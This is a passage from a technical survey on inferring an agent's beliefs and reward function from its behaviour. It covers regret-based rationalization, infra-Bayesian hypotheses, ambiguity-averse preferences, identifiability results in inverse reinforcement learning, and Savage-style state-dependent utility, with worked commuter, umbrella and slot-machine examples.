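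The distinction matters because optimal policies are usually too hard to compute. Learning theorists more often prove that an algorithm has low regret in every environment of some class. An observer can use the same standard for rationalizations and say that a hypothesis class H rationalizes π if the regret of π is at most some tolerance δ in every environment in H. With the utility function and δ fixed, the policy determines the set

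H_max = {e : Reg(π, e) ≤ δ}.

The definition implies that H rationalizes π exactly when H is a subset of H_max.

The observer can therefore learn which environments the agent's hypothesis class excludes, but not which it includes. If the policy has high regret in some environment, every admissible hypothesis class excludes that environment, so the exclusion is a shared property. But no environment belongs to every admissible class, because a class that fits the policy still fits after any one of its members is removed.

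For example, suppose an agent has 1,000 pulls on two slot machines, A and B, and each pull pays 1 or nothing. One policy always plays A. Another tries each machine 50 times and then stays with whichever paid more often. The table gives the regret per pull in three environments. In the last one, A always pays and B never does for the first 100 pulls, and then they switch.

| Policy | A pays 50%, B pays 30% | A pays 30%, B pays 80% | The machines switch after 100 pulls |
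|---|---|---|---|
| Always play A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Try both, then stay with the better | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

Let the tolerance be 0.1 per pull. Among machines with fixed odds, H_max for the first policy contains every pair in which B's chance of paying exceeds A's by no more than 0.1. The agent may be sure that A is better or think the two are about equal, but its class cannot contain the environment in the middle column. A standard bound on sampling error keeps the second policy's regret below 0.09 for any fixed odds, so its H_max contains every such pair. An observer therefore cannot rule out any fixed odds, but can still rule out the switching machines. In general, an observer can exclude fewer environments when the agent does well in more of them.

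The second agent may also have only one hypothesis, such as the environment in the first column. Its 50 pulls of B would then be a small waste that the tolerance allows. Lowering the tolerance shrinks H_max and would eventually exclude this explanation. At zero tolerance, H_max contains only environments in which the policy is exactly optimal.

H_max is convex, like the set of priors above. Suppose one of two environments is picked at random before the first step. No policy can do better in either environment than the best policy for that environment alone, so the regret in this mixture is at most the average of the two regrets.

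The rule that every subset of the class fits the policy depends on requiring low regret rather than the lowest regret. Suppose an agent minimizes its largest regret over its class and has a single pull on one of two machines. If it thinks either machine could be better, and a wrong choice would lose the same amount in both cases, it will toss a coin. If the class shrinks to the environment in which A is better, it will play A, so the coin toss doesn't fit the smaller class.

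### Hypotheses that are sets of distributions

The argument for H_max doesn't require a hypothesis to be a single environment, so it also works for infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Kosoy developed with Alex Appel. Kosoy explained it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a way to handle agents whose true environment is not among the hypotheses they can consider. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by its worst expected utility within that set. For example, a hypothesis could be that the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.6, with no further assumption about where in that range it lies.

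Let Θ be a hypothesis of this kind. The regret of π is now the highest worst-case value that any policy can achieve in Θ, minus the worst-case value of π in Θ. The observer can again collect every hypothesis for which this regret is at most δ, and the classes that rationalize π are again the subsets of that collection.

The collection always includes the hypothesis that anything might happen. If Θ contains every possible environment, it contains one where the utility is 0 whatever the agent does. No policy can then guarantee more than 0, so every policy has a regret of 0. This hypothesis therefore rationalizes all behavior, much as a reward of zero everywhere does when the reward is unknown.

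With a less extreme set, the agent may behave just like an ordinary Bayesian. In the umbrella example, taking the umbrella is worth 8 in any weather, while leaving it is worth 10(1 − p) if the probability of rain is p. If p ranges from 0.1 to 0.6, leaving it is worth 4 in the worst case, so the agent takes the umbrella. An agent that believed p = 0.6 would do the same.

This is an instance of a general result. Suppose the problem has finitely many steps, actions and observations, that the agent may randomize, and that the environments in Θ form a compact convex set. Compact means here that the set is bounded and includes its limit points. To average two environments, nature picks one of them at random before the first step. Expected utility is then linear both in the environment and in the probabilities with which the agent follows each deterministic policy. Under these conditions, the minimax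 theorem states that the order of choosing does not matter:

max_π min_e V(π, e) = min_e max_π V(π, e).

Let v be this common value. Let π\* be a policy that achieves the maximum on the left, and e\* an environment that achieves the minimum on the right. Then

v = min_e V(π\*, e) ≤ V(π\*, e\*) ≤ max_π V(π, e\*) = v.

All these quantities must be equal, so π\* is an optimal policy for the single environment e\*. Statisticians call a prior with this property least favorable, as *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) explains. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (2014) sets up the same game for Markov decision processes, with nature choosing among priors.

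An agent may also have a prior over several infra-Bayesian hypotheses. This is equivalent to having one larger set, which contains every average, weighted by the prior, of environments taken one from each hypothesis. If there are finitely many hypotheses, the minimax argument applies to this larger set. An ordinary Bayesian could therefore act the same way as any infra-Bayesian agent in a single problem that meets the conditions, so whether the agent's beliefs are a single distribution or a set is not a property shared by all rationalizations of its policy.

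Another slot-machine example shows that the conditions are necessary. The agent has one pull and knows that exactly one of two machines, A and B, pays 1, but not which. A third option pays 0.3 for certain. If the agent can randomize, its best worst-case expected payoff is 0.5, which it gets by tossing a coin to choose a machine, and in the least favorable environment each machine is equally likely to pay. If the agent cannot randomize, it takes the certain 0.3, because either machine might pay nothing. No probability that A pays makes this choice optimal, because at least one machine always has an expected payoff of at least 0.5. An observer who saw the choice could therefore conclude that the agent was not maximizing expected utility under any such probability.

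The single environment also explains less than the set does. If both machines are equally likely to pay, tossing a coin is optimal, but so is playing A every time. An observer who attributes this belief to the agent therefore could not have predicted the coin toss, even though it is consistent with the belief.

Even the worst-case rule may leave open how an agent behaves after surprising events. In an example from *subagent perfect minimax*, the agent first receives a dollar with an unknown probability and then chooses whether to take another. The worst case is that the first dollar never comes. An agent that always takes the second dollar is guaranteed at least one dollar, but so is an agent that refuses the second whenever it has received the first. Both are optimal in the worst case, because they act differently only if the first dollar comes. If the probability of the first dollar must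 be at least some positive number, only the agent that always takes the second dollar is optimal.

Kosoy also intends infra-Bayesianism for environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do. The minimax argument may fail for these because it compares policies in the same environment, and here changing the policy changes the environment. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind an open box containing a thousand. If the observer considers only environments in which the closed box's contents are already fixed, taking both boxes earns a thousand dollars more in every one. No belief about the contents can then rationalize leaving the thousand behind, but a hypothesis that links the contents to the policy can. An ordinary belief can also rationalize it if the observer admits environments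 in which the agent's choice determines the contents.

### What a full set of preferences adds

A policy is a single choice from the menu of all policies. An observer would learn far more by seeing the agent choose from many menus while its beliefs stayed the same. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) showed in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* that such an observer can recover the whole set of distributions if the agent follows the worst-case rule.

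In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, urn A contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn B contains 100 balls that are red or black in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given color. Many people don't care which color they bet on but prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B explains both preferences. If people don't prefer either color in urn B, that probability must be 1/2, and then a bet on urn B is as good as a bet on urn A. Similarly, in an experiment by Fox and Tversky, 90 pedestrians in Berkeley would pay on average about $41 for a pair of complementary bets on the temperature in San Francisco but only $25 for a similar pair on Istanbul.

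The worst-case rule can explain such preferences, and the observer can infer the set from them. Suppose a person with utility proportional to money is indifferent between betting on black from urn B and having a 40 percent chance of $100, and feels the same about red. The lowest probability in the set must then be 0.4 for each color, so the probability of black ranges from 0.4 to 0.6.

This is consistent with the minimax result, which concerns one problem at a time. Valuing the bet on black at 40 dollars fits the belief that black has probability 0.4, and valuing the bet on red at 40 dollars fits the belief that black has probability 0.6. A Bayesian with one fixed belief about the urn could not assign both values.

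Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem covers preferences over all acts, where an act assigns a lottery to each state of the world. The first of its two main axioms is that mixing each of two acts with the same certain prize never changes which of them the agent prefers. The second is uncertainty aversion, which means that an agent indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. In urn B, for example, tossing a coin to decide which color to bet on gives an even chance of winning regardless of what the urn contains. An agent satisfies these two axioms and standard ones such as transitivity exactly when it ranks acts by their worst expected utility over some closed convex set of distributions. The set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all acts, in which case any set fits.

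The proof of uniqueness is by contradiction. If two different sets represented the same preferences, one would contain a distribution that is not in the other. We could then construct an act whose expected utility under that distribution is lower than its minimum expected utility over the other set. The two sets would give this act different values, and so would imply different certain prizes that are as good as the act. The preferences can be consistent with only one of these implications, so the two sets cannot both represent them.

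The set is unique only because the theorem assumes the worst-case rule. Suppose one agent considers probabilities of black from 0.4 to 0.6 and weights the worst case by 3/4 and the best by 1/4. It values the bet on black at 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 60 = 45 dollars, and the bet on red at the same amount. A second agent considers only probabilities from 0.45 to 0.55 and looks only at the worst case, so it also values each bet at 45 dollars. With two colors, these agents agree about every possible bet, so an observer of their preferences cannot tell which agent perceives more uncertainty and which is more averse to it.

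Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, identified what can be recovered without assuming that the agent dislikes uncertainty. They call act f unambiguously preferred to act g if the agent still prefers f when both acts are mixed with any third act, in any proportion. Such a preference cannot come from f or g hedging against something. They proved that a unique closed convex set C of distributions exists such that f is unambiguously preferred to g exactly when f has at least as high an expected utility under every distribution in C. The agent's value for any act lies between that act's lowest and highest expected utility over C. For agents that follow the worst-case rule, C is the set that Gilboa and Schmeidler recover.

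For both agents above, C is the range from 0.45 to 0.55, although the first agent considers a wider range. If the first agent gave equal weight to the worst and best cases, it would behave exactly like someone who is certain that black has probability 1/2, and C would contain only that probability. Ghirardato and colleagues acknowledge that their method attributes no ambiguity to an agent that notices it but disregards it. The method can also attribute ambiguity where there is none, because people often violate the independence axiom even when they know all the odds, and the definition of C counts every such violation as a response to ambiguity.

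*Objective and Subjective Rationality* uses two preference relations based on the same set of probability distributions. The first ranks act f above act g only if f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every distribution in the set. The second covers choices the agent must make even when the first doesn't rank the options, and it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. An observer who had both relations would have two ways to measure the set. But in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) argues that a representation theorem only redescribes a class of behaviors in compact form, and that formal inference from behavior alone cannot show that the set in the theorem is what the agent believes. Nehring points out that Ellsberg's preferences might instead reflect different attitudes to risk from different sources, or a failure to use probabilities coherently.

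## When the environment and planner are known: what a policy fixes about the reward

This section assumes, as inverse reinforcement learning usually does, that the observer knows how the environment works and how the agent plans, but not the agent's reward function. It also assumes that the agent knows the environment, so false beliefs cannot explain its choices.

The theory describes the environment as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability τ(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, the probabilities of the starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for each transition. For example, a commuter walks to the office every morning through either a café or a park. The reward is 2 for reaching the café and 10 for arriving at the office from there, with coffee. It is 6 for reaching the park and 3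 for arriving from there, without coffee. The day ends at the office. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 for the café route and 6 + 0.9 × 3 = 8.7 for the park route.

The value V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted reward from state s onward. Its Q-function gives the expected discounted reward from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

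The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better or worse taking action a in state s is than following the policy from the start. If the commuter always goes through the café, being at home has a value of 11. Setting off for the park has a Q-value of 8.7, so its advantage is −2.3.

### Two changes to the reward that leave behavior the same

The first change is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state, with 0 for states where the process ends, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every transition from s to s′. If Φ is 10 at the café and 0 everywhere else, the reward for reaching the café becomes 2 + 9 = 11, and the reward for arriving at the office with coffee becomes 10 − 10 = 0. The café route is still worth 11 in total.

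The totals match because the agent gains Φ(s) when it enters a state s and loses it when it leaves, and the two amounts cancel after discounting. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every route. Shaping therefore lowers V(s) and every Q(s, a) by Φ(s) and leaves the advantages unchanged. The original commuter, who wants coffee at the office, takes the same route as the shaped one, who likes the café and doesn't care about having coffee later.

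The second change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose that going out without an umbrella leads to a soaking 20 percent of the time, and that a dry walk is worth 10 and a soaking 0. The average is 8. It is also 8 if a dry walk is worth 5 and a soaking 20, since 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8. So an agent that prefers getting soaked can have the same reason to leave the umbrella behind as one that prefers staying dry. A transition that never happens can have any reward, because it doesn't affect the average.

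### Optimal choice fixes only which actions are best

Theorem 3.2 of Skalse and colleagues describes exactly what an optimal policy leaves open. It assumes that the policy takes every optimal action with some positive probability, so that the observer knows any action it never takes is worse. A second reward function R₂ then fits the policy exactly when there is some function Ψ of the state for which

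E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the optimal actions and no others. Here Ψ acts as a new value function, which the observer may choose freely. The optimal actions must achieve this value and the others must fall short of it, by any amount.

In the commuter example, let Ψ be 11 at home, 10 at the café and 3 in the park. The reward for reaching the park can then be anything below 11 − 2.7 = 8.3. It could be 8.2, which makes the park almost as good as the best choice, or −1,000. All the reward functions that fit give the same best actions in each state, but they can rank suboptimal policies differently. If the commuter could also walk past the station but never did, the observer could not tell whether the station was a better second choice than the park.

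Without the assumption about unused actions, we could infer even less about the reward from the policy. The commuter might avoid the park despite liking it equally well, and a reward of zero everywhere would again fit the policy. An observer who sees only the agent's journeys, and not its whole policy, also learns little about the rewards in places the agent never visits. Those rewards can take almost any value, as long as they don't make it worthwhile for the agent to go there.

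### Noisy choice also fixes sizes

A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA\*(s, a)). A\* is the advantage under the best policy, and a larger β means less noise. For any two actions,

ln[π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = β[Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, b)].

If β is 1 and the café's advantage is 2.3, the commuter chooses the café on about 91 percent of mornings. An observer who knows β can work out the advantage from this frequency. An optimal commuter would choose the café every morning whether the advantage was 2.3 or 0.01.

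Entropy-maximizing agents, a related model, pursue reward plus α times the entropy, or randomness, of their choices. Unlike a Boltzmann-rational agent, which evaluates each action as if it would act optimally afterwards, an entropy-maximizing agent takes its own later randomness into account. In Skalse and Abate's example, a traveler who might miss a connection may favor a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections, even though a perfect planner would not.

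By Theorem 3.3, both kinds of policy determine the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The action probabilities determine every difference between Q-values within a state. Potential shaping can still shift all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, and S′-redistribution can still change how each action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes.

Neither freedom affects comparisons between policies in the same environment, because shaping changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount and S′-redistribution does not change it. If the noise level is known, the difference in expected reward between two policies is therefore the same under every rationalization.

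If the noise level is unknown, the observed policy does not fix the scale of the reward. A gap of 2.3 with β = 1 produces the same frequencies as a gap of 23 with β = 0.1. It still fixes the ratios between gaps and the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β is the only error in the Boltzmann model that never changes this ranking. If the observer needs only the best actions, the model can be wrong in more ways and still identify them correctly, as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

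Noise has the same effect when people compare sequences of events instead of acting. Skalse and colleagues consider someone who compares sequences of every length and makes more mistakes when two are close in value. If the noise follows the Boltzmann formula with a known β, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every possible transition exactly. Comparisons without mistakes give only a ranking of the sequences. The observer infers the size of a difference in value from the rate of mistakes, so the extra information depends on the noise having exactly this form.

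### Immediate and future reward

For an entropy-maximizing agent, a formula lists all the reward functions that fit. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive it for rewards r(s, a) that depend only on the state and action. The derivation starts from two facts about the agent's policy. Its soft value, which includes the entropy bonus, is

V(s) = α ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α),

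and it takes action a with probability π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α). Taking logarithms in the second equation and writing out Q gives

α ln π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

Solving for the reward, and writing v for the unknown value function, gives

r(s, a) = α ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

The formula for r works with any function v. When we substitute this r into the equation for the soft value, the terms in E[v(s′)] cancel, leaving α ln Σₐ π(a | s) exp(v(s)/α), which equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. So v is the soft value function for this reward, and π is the agent's policy.

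Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 5 states and 3 actions, the reward function has 15 numbers. The policy gives only 10 independent numbers, because the third probability in each state follows from the other two. The 5 unknowns left over are the values v(s), one per state.

Suppose that in some state the agent takes action a with probability 0.8 and action b with probability 0.2, that α = 1 and γ = 0.9, and that the actions lead to different states s′ₐ and s′ᵦ. The soft Q-values must differ by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386, under every rationalization. The immediate rewards satisfy

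r(s, a) − r(s, b) = 1.386 − 0.9[v(s′ₐ) − v(s′ᵦ)].

| v(s′ₐ) − v(s′ᵦ) | Difference in soft Q-value | Difference in immediate reward | Chance of a if both actions led to the same state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 80% |
| 1.54 | 1.386 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.386 | −0.414 | 40% |

In the first row, the agent likes a for its own sake. In the last, it likes a less than b but accepts it for what follows. The rationalizations therefore differ in the sign of the difference in immediate reward, even though the observer knows the planner, the noise level and the environment. Cao and colleagues point out that a common method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, tacitly corresponds to the first row because it treats the value function as constant, as if the agent did not look ahead.

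Economists had found the same gap in models of how people make a series of choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Economists often close the gap by setting the reward of one action to zero in every state, which is enough to determine v. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to general state and action spaces, including infinite ones. In that setting, the reward can also take any values on a set of states and actions that the agent has zero probability of reaching.

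### Isolating the shared part

An observer can avoid choosing a value function by working only with quantities that shaping cannot change. One such quantity is the difference in worth between two routes of equal length that connect the same two states. In the commuter example, the café route is worth 2.3 more than the park route both before and after shaping, because shaping adds the same amount to both. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare this to vector calculus. Potential shaping corresponds to a gradient, and the quantity it leaves unchanged corresponds to a curl, which is zero for every gradient.

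These comparisons can capture everything that potential shaping leaves fixed. If every state can follow every other, two reward functions that agree on all comparisons between two-step routes differ only by potential shaping.

A second approach converts every reward function to a standard form, so that functions that differ only in irrelevant ways become identical. Adam Gleave and colleagues took this approach in 2020 with EPIC, a method for measuring the distance between reward functions. EPIC adds the discounted average reward for leaving the new state to each transition's reward, then subtracts a constant and the average reward for leaving the old state. This removes shaping because any potential cancels out, but it leaves S′-redistribution in place because the averages come from a fixed distribution and not from the actual environment.

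STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of measures that Skalse and Abate describe, removes both. One version picks any fixed policy and replaces the reward by

E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where V is the value of that policy under R. By the definition of Q, this is just the policy's advantage function. If the fixed policy is "go through the café", both the original and the shaped commuter get 0 for setting off to the café and −2.3 for setting off to the park. With 4 states and 2 actions in each, a reward function has 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 numbers, but its standard form has only 4 independent ones.

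STARC then divides the standard form by its size, which removes the scale, and measures the distance between the results. The distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the environment the same way. It also limits how much an agent can lose under one reward function by switching to a policy that the other ranks at least as high. That loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. Conversely, a large distance guarantees that some such switch causes a large loss. Measures that provide both the upper and lower bounds on loss can differ from one another only by bounded factors.

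By this standard, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximizing policies leave no ambiguity about the reward in the environment where the observer sees them, because all the reward functions that fit are at distance 0 from one another. For an optimal policy, the distance between reward functions that fit is usually positive.

### When the environment changes

The agreement can break down completely when the environment changes. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues covers a change in transition probabilities from τ₁ to τ₂. For any reward function R₁ and any choice of target number for each state and action, there is a reward function R₂ that differs from R₁ only by S′-redistribution under τ₁, but whose average reward under τ₂ equals the target for every state and action where τ₁ and τ₂ differ.

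The proof solves two linear equations for each state and action. In the umbrella example, let d be the reward for a dry walk and w the reward for a soaking. The agent's behavior when the chance of a soaking was 20 percent fixes the average at 8. If the chance rises to 50 percent and the target is L, the equations are

0.8d + 0.2w = 8 and 0.5d + 0.5w = L.

These equations have a solution for every L, because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. The original rewards of 10 and 0 give L = 5. For L = 100, d is about −53 and w is about 253.

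Even a tiny change in the environment is enough. If the chance of a soaking rises only to 21 percent, L = 100 requires d = −1,832 and w = 7,368. The theorem allows these values because it doesn't limit rewards. An observer who knew that all rewards lay between −10 and 10 could conclude that this change moves the average by at most 0.2.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to step right moves right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. One reward function gives 1 for every move with a rightward component. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each of the two rightward diagonals, which also averages 1. Both reverse the signs for leftward moves and give 0 for moving straight up or down, so they produce the same behavior on this grid. On a grid that isn't slippery, an agent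 with the first reward function goes right and an agent with the second goes left.

These examples depend on rewards that vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, there is nothing to redistribute, and Theorem 4.2 no longer applies. Some ambiguity about new environments still remains. The formula of Cao and colleagues subtracts an average of v over the next states, using the old transition probabilities. When those probabilities change, this term no longer cancels the future value. In the last column of the table, where both actions now lead to the same state, the probability that the agent chooses a ranges from 40 to 80 percent under those three explanations alone. Attaching the reward for a soaking to a separate "soaked" state does not remove the ambiguity, because v is free at that state too.

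A change in the discount factor causes a similar problem, because shaping cancels only at the discount it was designed for. If γ falls to 0.5, the original commuter values the café route at 2 + 5 = 7 and the park route at 6 + 1.5 = 7.5, and switches to the park. The shaped commuter still values the café route at 11 and keeps taking it. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the discount, however small, reward functions that fit the old behavior can be as far apart as STARC allows, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. The same holds for any change in the transition probabilities if rewards may depend on the next state.

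### What more environments add

Observing the agent after such a change reduces the ambiguity. Suppose both actions in the table now lead to the same state. The agent's choice then doesn't affect its future, so it depends only on the immediate rewards. If the agent takes action *a* 80 percent of the time, the first row is correct, and if it takes action *a* 40 percent of the time, the last row is correct.

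Cao and colleagues prove more generally that at most one reward function r(s, a) fits, up to an added constant, if an observer sees entropy-maximizing behavior for the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two discount factors that separate present from future reward well enough. Each environment has its own unknown value function, but both must give the same reward for every state and action. With 10 states and 5 actions, this yields 50 equations for 20 unknown values. The environments differ enough if these equations leave only constant shifts undetermined.

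Two environments that barely differ are of little use in practice. Suppose the second environment sends both actions to the same state 1 percent of the time and otherwise works like the first, and that nothing later changes. The difference in log odds between the two environments is then 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 times the difference in v. An error of 0.01 in the measured log odds would shift the estimated difference in v by about 1.1, more than half the range covered by the table.

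Optimal agents require more observations, because each choice reveals only which option the agent prefers, not by how much. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who watches an agent in several suitably chosen environments can identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to scale and an added constant. Changing the environment can reveal how strong a preference is. If an agent prefers a sure trip to the café to a 60 percent chance of a day at the beach, but not to a 70 percent chance, its point of indifference lies between those two probabilities.

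Restricting the rewards can replace some of this data. If the reward in the table depends only on the current state, the two actions have the same immediate reward, and the middle row must be right. If rewards may also depend on the next state, the observer needs more environments. Each environment reveals at most one average over an action's outcomes, so an action with ten possible outcomes requires at least ten environments.

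### Choosing one reward function from those that fit

An observer often has data from only one environment but must act in another. The reward functions that fit the data are called the feasible set, and researchers have recently studied which member to use, or whether to use a member at all.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the reward function with the smallest worst-case error for the task at hand, so a different task may require a different choice. In their example, a driver who is late travels at 100 km/h where the limit is 50. The driver may always go fast, or may break the limit only when late. On a day when the driver is on time, the first explanation predicts 100 km/h and the second predicts 50. The safest guess is 75, which is never wrong by more than 25. Neither explanation predicts 75, so the best choice is a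 reward function that the observer knows to be false.

The same researchers later compromised between assuming the best and preparing for the worst by minimizing the average regret over a bounded part of the feasible set, in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025). Some bound is necessary because shaping can make rewards arbitrarily large. Expected reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy with the lowest average regret is the best policy for the average reward function.

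The average depends on the shape of the bounded part. Lazzati and Metelli show that limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 can favor some policies over others before the observer has seen anything. They bound the values and advantages instead, which gives every policy the same weight in the original environment, though not necessarily in a new one.

For an entropy-maximizing agent whose policy reaches every state, the resulting average is ln π(a | s), up to scale and an added constant. This is Cao and colleagues' formula with a constant v, as in the first row of the table. For an optimal agent with a deterministic policy, the average in every state the agent visits is 1 for the action it takes and 0 for any other. Armstrong and Mindermann paired this reward function with their greedy planner.

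Unsurprisingly, then, the method mostly imitates the expert. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on 10-by-10 grids, including new environments where the four movement actions had reversed effects. The policies it produced tended to repeat the demonstrated actions in the states where the expert had taken them. This may be sensible when nothing more is known, but it adds no evidence about what the expert wanted.

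Other researchers choose a reward for its simplicity or statistical convenience. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the reward is sparse, meaning mostly zero, or has low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate it. Sparsity does not always single out one reward. If the commuter's choices imply a gap of 2.3, they fit a reward of 2.3 for reaching the café and zero elsewhere, but they also fit a reward of about 2.56 for arriving at the office with coffee and zero elsewhere.

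Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use least squares to pick a single reward function, giving more weight to the states and actions that occur most often. Because this picks out one reward function, they can prove how quickly an estimate approaches it as data accumulate. They describe it as a representative of the compatible reward functions and acknowledge that the underlying ambiguity remains.

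## When beliefs and utilities are both unknown: what their products fix

If the observer knows neither the agent's beliefs nor its utilities, a bet on an event has two possible explanations. The agent may think the event is likely, or it may value the prize more if the event happens. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that appears to separate these explanations, but it relies on an assumption that no choice can confirm.

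### How Savage's theorem finds a probability

In Savage's theorem, an act gives some prize in every possible state of the world, and the observer knows which of any two acts the agent prefers. If these preferences satisfy Savage's postulates, there is exactly one probability function, and one utility function up to the choice of zero and unit, for which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

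If an agent would rather win $100 on event A than on event B, the observer infers that it thinks A more likely. Savage's third postulate requires the agent to rank prizes the same way in every state that matters to it, and his fourth requires bets to rank events the same way whatever the stakes. He also assumes that the observer can divide the states very finely. If the agent would rather bet on rain than on a lottery in which 79 of 100 tickets win, but prefers the lottery when 80 win, its probability of rain is between 0.79 and 0.80. Once the observer knows the probabilities, it can measure utilities by offering gambles.

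This method assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) examines what happens without that assumption, using a case that the game theorist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr. Smith is a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants a decision theorist to work out from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. But money may be worth more or less to him if she dies.

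Sometimes his bets reveal the problem. Suppose he gives her a 50 percent chance of living, and x dollars are worth x to him if she lives but only √x if she dies, because he would become more cautious. He can bet on her death or on an event that has probability 0.1 and can happen only if she lives. With $100 at stake he prefers the less likely event, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 and 0.5 × √100 = 5. With $9 at stake he prefers to bet on her death, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 = 1.5. His preference between the two bets changes with the stake, which violates the fourth postulate, so the observer knows the method has failed.

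If every dollar would be worth half as much to him after her death, his bets still satisfy all of Savage's postulates. He believes she has a 1/2 chance of surviving, so a dollar is worth 0.5 to him as a bet on her survival and 0.25 as a bet on her death. The theorem therefore assigns survival a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/2. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, the theorem assigns her death a probability of 0.

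### Why only the products matter

Let p(s) be the agent's probability for state s and u(s, x) the worth of prize x in that state. An act that gives prize f(s) in state s has the expected utility Σₛ p(s)u(s, f(s)). Now take any other probabilities q and utilities v with

p(s)u(s, x) = q(s)v(s, x)

for every state and prize. Every term of the sum stays the same, so every act keeps its value. The observer can choose any q that gives positive probability to the same states as p, and then set v(s, x) = p(s)u(s, x)/q(s).

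For example, suppose Mr. Smith and Mr. Jones are in the same position, and winning nothing is worth 0 to both of them in either case.

| | If she lives | If she dies |
|---|---|---|
| Smith's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worth of $100 to Smith | 10 | 10 |
| Product | 5 | 5 |
| Jones's probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Worth of $100 to Jones | 6.25 | 25 |
| Product | 5 | 5 |

Jones is more optimistic about the operation but would need money much more as a widower. Both men value a $100 bet on either outcome at 5, and a guaranteed $100 at 10. If utility is proportional to the amount of money under each outcome, they also agree about every other bet. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives the general method, which is to multiply the probability of each state by any positive number γ(s), rescale the results to add up to 1, and divide the utilities in that state by γ(s). Here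 γ is 1.6 for survival and 0.4 for death.

Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, state what preferences do fix when the prizes can be lotteries with known odds. If the preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, the value of an act is a sum of numbers w(s, x), one for the prize it gives in each state. These numbers are unique except that the observer may multiply all of them by one positive constant and add a separate constant d(s) in each state. The added constants make no difference, because every act gives some prize in every state and so receives all of them. They cancel when we subtract the numbers for two prizes in the same state. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, all rationalizations therefore share the weighted differences

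p(s)[u(s, x) − u(s, y)],

up to one common positive scale.

These differences determine how much the agent would give up in one state for a gain in another. They also determine its attitude to risk within each state, since p(s) cancels in the ratio of two differences there. But as Baccelli points out, the only safe conclusion about the agent's beliefs is that it gives positive probability to any event that matters to its preferences. An observer cannot even conclude that the agent thinks one event more likely than another.

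A policy fixes less than this because it shows only the act the agent chose, which gives one inequality for each act the agent passed over, as in the umbrella example. If a husband must place a $100 bet on either survival or death and picks survival, the weighted difference for survival is at least as large as the one for death, but it could be equal or a thousand times larger. To find the ratio, the observer must know when he would switch. If he is indifferent between $100 if she dies and a 50 percent chance of $100 if she lives, the difference for survival is exactly twice the one for death.

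### What evidence adds

Now suppose that each husband sees the result of a scan before he bets. The result changes his beliefs about the operation but not how much he would value money in either case. Karni makes this assumption part of the definition of a Bayesian decision maker, whose tastes do not change with new information.

Choose two prizes x and y, and write Δ(s) for u(s, x) − u(s, y). Full preferences after a signal o fix the weighted differences p(s | o)Δ(s) up to a common scale. They therefore fix the ratio between any two states s and t,

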